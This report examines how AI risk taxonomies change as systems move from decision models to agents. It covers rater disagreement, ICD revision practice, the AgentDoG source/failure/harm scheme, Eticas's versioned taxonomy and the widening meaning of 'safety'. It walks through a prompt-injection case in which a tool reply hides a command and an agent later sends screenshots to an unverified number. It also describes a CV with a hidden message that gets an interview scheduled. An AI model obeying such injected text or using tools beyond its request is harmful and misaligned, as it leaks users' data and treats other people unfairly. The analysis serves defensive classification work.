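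People agree far less about how serious a risk is. In *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps programmers foresee harms, seven raters judged 895 possible harms, with three raters for each. Their agreement was 0.14 on likelihood and 0.09 on severity, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could be a problem for schemes that rank systems, such as Singapore's matrix and Germany's pyramid, because they depend on those two judgements. Officials with detailed guidance would probably agree more, but two assessors who agree that a hiring tool may discriminate could still put it in different tiers.

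This limits what anyone can conclude from small changes in a category's share of incidents. A rise from 10% to 13%, for example, may only mean that a different person classified the incidents.

### Lasting, stretched, late and dropped

The evidence supports a rough grouping of the categories into four types, though placing each category is a matter of judgement. A *lasting* category has kept much the same meaning from decision models to agents. A *stretched* category has kept its name but now covers different events. A *late* category appeared in most schemes years after researchers had described it, and a *dropped* category has disappeared from at least one important scheme.

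| Group | Category | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting | Discrimination | In the Turing guide of 2019 and China's 2026 list; nine full matches out of ten |
| Lasting | Privacy | In the same two lists; 56% of frameworks; top five in AGORA |
| Lasting | Unreliable systems | In the bank guidance of 2011; 56% of frameworks; top five in AGORA |
| Stretched | Cyberattacks | Writers mostly blamed people; agents now attack without instructions |
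| Stretched | False or inaccurate output | The mistake may now be an action, such as deleting a file |
| Stretched | Overreliance | Now includes workers who can no longer check an agent's work |
| Late | Loss of control | In research by 2015; in official schemes from 2024 |
| Late | Deception by the AI itself | In Yampolskiy's 2015 paper; two full matches out of ten |
| Late | Multi-agent risks | Flash crash in 2010; an MIT subdomain in 2025 |
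| Dropped | Insecure plugins | OWASP removed the entry in 2024 |
| Dropped | Persuasion | OpenAI removed it in 2025 and partly restored it in 2026 |
| Dropped | AI that becomes self-aware | In China's 2024 list; absent from the matching entry in 2026 |

Discrimination is the category with the strongest evidence of having lasted. It appears in research lists, laws, incident records and the crosswalk, and the people affected would recognise the harm whether a scoring model or an agent had rejected them. However, the *International AI Safety Report* left it out in 2026 to concentrate on other risks, so a prominent document can drop a category that the field as a whole still uses.

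The stretched categories are the easiest to misread, because a chart of incidents would not show that a category had come to cover different kinds of events. For example, a company could record 20 cyberattacks in 2023 and 20 in 2026, with criminals responsible for all of the first 20 and the company's own AI agents responsible for five of the second 20.

Few categories were dropped because the danger had gone away. The risks from tools remained after OWASP dropped a product name, as did the risks from persuasion after OpenAI changed its criteria. Self-awareness is different because the newer Chinese entry describes testable behaviour.

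AI welfare doesn't fit any of the four groups. A literature review in MIT's collection raised the subject in 2016, but only one of the other 73 frameworks mentions it, and AGORA's documents rarely cover it. Calling it late would assume that the other writers will eventually have to include it. That depends on whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally, which we can't determine by counting frameworks.

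## What helps a classification survive technical change

Some categories, such as discrimination, last because they cover problems that exist whatever software a company uses. A classification's design also affects how easily it can be updated. Doctors and lawyers faced the problem of keeping classifications current long before AI.

### Lessons from medicine and law

Countries record causes of death using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. *Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, describes a conflict in its design between doctors, who want new codes as medicine advances, and statisticians, who want to keep the old ones so that they can compare one decade with another. For most of the twentieth century, the compromise was to revise the classification about every ten years.

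Revising a classification can distort the statistics based on it. When the United States moved its death records from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases to the tenth in 1999, the National Center for Health Statistics classified deaths from 1996 under both. About 30% fewer of these deaths counted as influenza or pneumonia under the tenth. Statisticians knew from this comparison how far to adjust the older totals.

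The ICD also has residual codes for cases that fit nowhere else. The tenth revision has one for "other viral pneumonia" and another for "viral pneumonia, unspecified". Doctors use the first when they know the virus but the list has no code for it, and the second when they don't know the virus. If use of the first code rises, the list is probably out of date, while a rise in the second is more likely to come from poor testing or record-keeping. The ICD also reserves some codes for emergencies, and the World Health Organization used one for COVID-19 in early 2020 without waiting for the next revision.

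David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why rules for new technology are hard to time, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. He recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse and actively looking for signs that they were wrong.

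Lawyers have tried to make rules outlast technical change by writing them in technology-neutral terms. A law that requires a lamp on every horse-drawn carriage is useless once people drive cars, while one that requires every vehicle to be visible at night still works. But drivers can't tell from the broader law whether a reflector is enough. *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Bert-Jaap Koops, 2006) argues that lawmakers have to balance how long a rule will last against how much certainty it gives. According to *Recurring Dilemmas* (Lyria Bennett Moses, 2007), technical change can make a rule obsolete, make it cover too much or too little, or leave people unsure whether it applies. Neutral wording helps prevent obsolescence but can add to the uncertainty. The EU's definition of an AI system, for example, covers agents without amendment but leaves companies unsure which duties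 follow.

These ideas suggest five choices for anyone designing an AI risk classification. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Design choice | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Sort by harm before technology | Fairly good |
| Record source, failure and harm separately | Good for adding new risks, weak for consistent labelling |
| Watch the catch-all category | Plausible, with one useful measurement |
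| Give entries versions, and promote or retire them | Some practical examples, but no test of the results |
| Set powers and dates for amendment | Dates have led to revisions, but powers alone have not |

### Harm or technology

Categories named after a product have aged fastest. OWASP's "insecure plugin design" lasted for one edition. Categories based on a type of harm have lasted longer, because the ways people can suffer change more slowly than technology does. For example, the Alan Turing Institute's 2019 category for discrimination would still cover an agent that discriminates against job applicants.

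Kinds of harm do change, though. Few people in 2019 could have grieved for an AI companion that a company had switched off. Harm categories also last partly because they are broad, and a broad category may do little to help prevent the next accident. If a hiring tool rejects a good candidate, the cause may be biased training data or a rival's CV with hidden instructions for the tool. These problems need different fixes even though they harm the candidate in the same way.

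A sensible compromise is to use harms as the main headings and list technical causes in a lower, more easily replaced layer. This resembles the balance Koops wanted in law. The headings would keep their meaning for years, and engineers would still have an up-to-date list of what to check.

### One attack in three dimensions

*AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, goes further by classifying each unsafe event in three ways. It presents small models that check the full record of an agent's work for unsafe steps. When they find one, they label where the risk came from (8 options), how the agent failed (14 options) and what harm followed (10 options). These 32 labels can describe 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations.

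Liu and colleagues object to lists that treat "prompt injection" and "unauthorised access" as two risks of the same kind. Prompt injection is a way for a risk to enter a system, while unauthorised access is something that happens afterwards. One attack could involve both, so two people might correctly file it in different places.

In one example, a user asks an agent to find the most active member of a company discussion group and congratulate them on WhatsApp. The agent correctly identifies Linda Park, who has 14 comments. It then requests screenshots from a tool, whose output contains a hidden command to ignore earlier instructions and send images to a particular phone number. The agent notices the command and decides not to obey it. A few steps later, it sends screenshots to an unverified number anyway, then congratulates someone called Jane Doe.

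| Dimension | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Indirect prompt injection | A tool's reply contained a hidden command |
| Failure | Tool misuse in a specific context | The agent used WhatsApp for something the user had not requested |
| Harm | Functional and opportunity harm | The agent did not do its job properly |

Each label is useful to different people. Those who connect tools to the agent need to know the source, those who train the agent need to know that it changed its decision, and the user's manager needs to know the result.

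The harm label is debatable because screenshots went from a company's internal systems to a stranger's phone, which could also be a privacy harm. The scheme allows only one label per dimension, so a count of privacy harms would miss this case. "Functional and opportunity harm" is also partly a catch-all, because its definition includes poor performance "not captured by other harm categories".

In another example, a job applicant hides a message in a CV saying that the CV has already passed an automated check. The screening agent treats the message as true and schedules an interview. The source is again an instruction hidden in outside material, but the harm would probably be unfairness to the other applicants. An analyst using three dimensions can group these two attacks by source or separate them by harm, while a scheme based on source or harm alone would allow only one of these.

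### Adding two new products

The laboratory soon had to update its lists. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*, extended them to two agent products. OpenClaw works across a user's tools, accounts and messages, and OpenAI's Codex writes and runs code. They kept the three dimensions and the original wording of every entry, and added new entries alongside:

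| Dimension | Original entries | Added for OpenClaw | Added for Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Failure | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Harm | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The harm list needed one addition, for breaches of legal and record-keeping requirements, while each of the other lists needed seven. This supports using harms as the main headings. But the evidence comes from only one laboratory over a few months, and the catch-all in the harm list may have absorbed cases that would otherwise have needed a new entry.

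*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a later report from the same laboratory, explains that the dimensions stayed fixed because a separate taxonomy for each product would have made results impossible to compare. Forcing new risks into the nearest old category could also mislead people, so the laboratory adds an entry when the old list doesn't cover a risk, and adds a note when an old entry still applies but looks different in a new product. For example, "corrupted tool feedback" now has a note that in Codex it can include a misleading test result.

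Some of the new entries may not last because they rely on the names that particular products use for their add-ons. One covers poisoned "skills" and plug-ins in OpenClaw, and another covers poisoned software packages and connectors in Codex, although the danger is nearly the same. OWASP's plugin category had this weakness too.

Yang and colleagues made another choice that should age better. They recommend recording excessive permissions or a missing backup as separate facts about each event rather than as types of risk, along with whether the action was reversible and whether it needed approval. This would have helped with the online shop's deletion of 3,000 accounts, since an analyst could later count every irreversible action that nobody approved, whatever its category.

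### Why the failure label is hardest

Separate dimensions don't guarantee that people or machines will choose the right labels. Liu and colleagues tested several models on 250 unsafe records:

| Dimension | Best specialised model | Best general model | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 82% | 42% | About 13% |
| Failure | 32% | 22% | About 7% |
| Harm | 59% | 38% | 10% |

Even the best model chose the wrong type of failure in two out of three cases. The general models dated from 2025 or very early 2026, so newer ones may do better. But people also have trouble classifying failures. In the study of AI incidents involving children, researchers agreed less about how a system had failed than about the type of harm. Liu and colleagues describe unauthorised access as a harm in one passage and as a form of agent behaviour in another.

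The specialised models had an advantage because the same process produced their training examples and the test. In that process, a program picked one label from each list and wrote a story to match, so every story had a suitable label. Such a test can measure how well a model uses the lists, but it can't reveal risks missing from them.

### What a growing catch-all can reveal

Real cases are more likely to reveal a gap, as long as somebody tracks which categories they are put in. If the managers of the hypothetical hospital had agreed to review their register when more than one report in ten was filed under "other software fault", they would have noticed much earlier that the category was becoming a catch-all.

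They would also have needed to know why "other" was growing. Busy staff may choose it because it is the quickest option, or a report may lack the details needed for a better choice. Separating "other" from "unspecified", as the ICD does, would help. An incident database could use one code for incidents that are understood but fit no category, and another for incidents where it is unclear what happened. The second would probably be common for AI, because outsiders often know the harm but not the technical cause.

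A category can be a catch-all even if its name sounds specific. Workers put 52% of their answers in MIT's system safety domain, for example. Maintainers of a scheme should therefore watch its largest categories as well as residual ones such as "other".

La Malfa and colleagues offer a practical way to act on the warning. They looked for recurring themes among the cases that didn't fit the older list. If a theme belonged under an existing category, they added a subcategory, and if it didn't, they added a new category. An organisation could do the same with a few hundred reports from an overcrowded category.

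Tracking the size of a catch-all category could plausibly keep a classification current, but this is still unproven. The 52% result shows that researchers can detect a catch-all, but none of the main AI schemes has a well-documented revision prompted by a catch-all growing too large. The EU could try this with little effort by counting how often authorities use the catch-all code in its new list for inspectors.

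### How Eticas promotes and retires entries

When the maintainers of a scheme find a gap, they need a way to add an entry without breaking old records. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* describes the most detailed system for doing this. Eticas, which sells AI audits, released version 3.0 of the taxonomy in July 2026.

Eticas separates a risk from its mechanisms, the ways it can occur. For example, "leakage of sensitive information" is a risk with several mechanisms. In one, a user gives a model personal data and the model later reveals it to someone else. In another, the model repeats personal data from its training material. If engineers discover a new way for information to leak, Eticas can add a mechanism without changing the risk category, so the total number of leaks remains comparable with earlier totals.

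The separation matters for tests as well. Eticas gives its worst severity score when a model reveals user-supplied data in 60% of trials, but the threshold for training data is 30%. It says this is because users who supplied the data have some idea of the exposure, whereas people whose details were in the training data have none. It illustrates the method with published results for an early version of GPT-4, where an average would have hidden how easily the model's protection failed. The model revealed email addresses in none of the trials when given no example of a leak, in 51% when given one example, and in 84% when given three.

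Every entry is either "emerging" or "established". An established entry needs a stable definition, a list of mechanisms, and matches in other frameworks. Eticas publishes the established entries and keeps the emerging ones private:

| Level | Public | Not yet public | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Sub-groups | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| Subcategories | 32 | 38 | 25 |

Eticas has retired 25 of the 95 subcategories in these counts, but retiring a subcategory doesn't necessarily mean that the danger went away. For example, the leakage entry used to cover only personal data, and Eticas retired that version when it widened the entry to include confidential business information. The old web address now leads to the new entry, and each audit records which version of the taxonomy the auditors used, so someone who reads an old audit can find out what its categories meant. China's yearly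 editions have no comparable way to follow an entry from one list to the next.

Eticas added agentic AI as a private category in version 1.1 of its classification, with two sub-groups and seven subcategories. It made the category public in version 1.2, after matching it to other frameworks and running pilot tests.

Eticas's procedure is careful, but because it requires outside matches, an entry may stay private if no other framework mentions the risk, which is when a warning would be most valuable. DeepMind's researchers handled this better in 2021 by publishing "anticipated" risks alongside "observed" ones. More than half of Eticas's active subcategories are private, so outsiders can't check whether the company spotted a danger early or missed it.

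The company also has a commercial reason, which it declares, to keep its detailed tests private and to emphasise how much auditors can add to a list of risks. The full tests it has published cover privacy and bias, so there is no public evidence yet that its entries for agents work as well in an audit.

### Do older frameworks really miss agents?

Eticas matched its eight public categories to 18 other frameworks and reported that the older ones hardly cover agents. Counting the entries in its comparison gives these results for five of the categories:

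| Eticas category | Close or exact match | Weaker match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

The EU's AI Act and NIST's original framework have provisions that fit agents only weakly, and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 has none that fit. According to Eticas, this is because such documents take years to negotiate, while agents became common in about eighteen months. An auditor who relied on those documents alone would probably miss some of an agent's risks.

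However, a framework can have few or no matches for a topic because of its purpose as well as its date. Four of the 11 frameworks with no match for agentic AI are technical standards on transparency, privacy, bias or explanation, which would contain little about agents in general at any date. Environmental impact has even fewer close matches than agentic AI, though it is not a new subject.

Some individual judgements are also questionable. Eticas writes that the frameworks that directly cover agents all date from 2025 or later, but its table lists a close match for AIR 2024, which was drawn from government rules and company policies. The table shows no match for MIT's repository, although the repository has had a subdomain for multi-agent risks since 2025. Eticas also used the second edition of China's framework, and two months later a third edition with a separate heading for agents replaced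 it. The general finding is probably right, but the exact counts depend on one company's reading of 18 documents.

Eticas also ran the comparison in the other direction, looking in its own taxonomy for each of the twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. This is a good habit for anyone building a classification, because a table of its existing categories can't reveal one it lacks. Seven of the risks had direct coverage, four had partial coverage, and intellectual property had no real equivalent, a gap Eticas acknowledged instead of claiming a weak match.

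### Who may change the list, and when

A private company can update its taxonomy whenever it likes, but a public authority needs both the legal power to do so and a reason to use it. The European Commission has the power to extend the AI Act's high-risk list but has not used it. China's committee, by contrast, publishes a new edition each September, and Canada has repeatedly changed its questionnaire as a result of regular reviews.

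This suggests that scheduling reviews does more to keep a classification current than granting a power to amend it, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, because China's framework is voluntary, while a change to the EU's list would impose costly duties. Scheduled reviews also don't ensure that the changes are good or come when people need them. The ICD's emergency codes suggest that it would help to let officials give a new risk a provisional entry immediately and decide at the next scheduled review whether to keep it. The provisional entry need not impose any duties, so a mistake would be easy to reverse, as Collingridge advised.

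The power to update a scheme also has to cover the part that needs updating. California's yearly review, for example, will not cover the definition of a reportable incident.

### The case for leaving categories alone

There are good reasons to doubt that revising a classification is worth the trouble. One is that revision makes it harder to compare figures over time. If a regulator changes its definition of an AI accident every year, nobody can tell whether accidents are becoming more common. The American figures for pneumonia show how much a new definition can change the numbers, even in a field with long experience and trained coders.

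Companies also need to plan. A firm that spends two years preparing a hiring tool for the EU's high-risk rules will lose money if the rules change a month before launch. Large firms can pay lawyers to follow each revision, but a start-up may stay out of the market. For start-ups, an imperfect category that everyone understands may be better than a more accurate one that changes every year.

The most serious objection to revising a classification is that any revision is a chance to weaken the rules. Businesses have more money and a stronger motive to lobby over a definition than the people it protects do. AI developers that write their own rules don't need to lobby, and both OpenAI and Anthropic loosened earlier promises while updating their policies. A fixed rule can restrain the people who wrote it, which is sometimes its main purpose.

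Revising rules can strengthen them as well as weaken them. The EU strengthened its rules in July 2026 by banning AI systems that make fake intimate images. An outdated rule can weaken protection even if nobody changes its wording, as California's reporting threshold did in the Hugging Face case.

Much of the conflict disappears if different parts of a scheme change at different speeds. The main headings can stay fixed while the detailed entries under them change, as in the Shanghai laboratory's scheme. Regulators can give companies a transition period. They can also classify one set of old cases under both editions, as the American statisticians did, to show how much of a trend comes from the new definitions. For a few hundred AI incidents, this would take a small team a few weeks at most. Lowered standards are harder to prevent, but publishing a comparison of the old and new wording makes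 them easier to notice.

### When "safety" itself changes meaning

A heading's meaning can change even when its wording stays the same. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the meaning of "safety" has widened as AI has changed. The term "concept creep" comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual spread of words about harm to more cases. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and deliberate aggression between children, but now includes milder acts and the behaviour of adults at work.

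They start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that doesn't create an unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. They find that AI safety has expanded in two directions. It now covers different kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction. It also covers less severe harm, such as anxiety or low mood after long conversations with a chatbot, whereas engineers had mainly worried about death, injury and serious psychological damage.

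Fearnley and Habli see benefits and drawbacks in giving "safety" a wider meaning. It encourages companies to look for harms they would once have ignored and to specify which ones they have dealt with. But it causes disputes about what the field is for. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that an international declaration in 2023 had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". If the word covers everything, a company can present almost any improvement to a model as progress on safety.

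Their evidence is a selection of documents rather than a count over time, and their result depends on the starting point. Concern about extinction is new compared with the engineering of cars and power stations, but in AI research it dates back to at least 2015, when Yampolskiy was already writing about machines that take over. The word's meaning can also narrow, as it did when the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy in 2026.

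The meaning of "safety" matters for any law or database that uses the word without defining it. According to Fearnley and Habli, Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, included biased outputs among "safety-relevant properties". California's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A biased hiring tool could therefore count as a safety problem for the British institute but fall far outside California's definition, so adding up "safety incidents" from the two places would produce a meaningless total.
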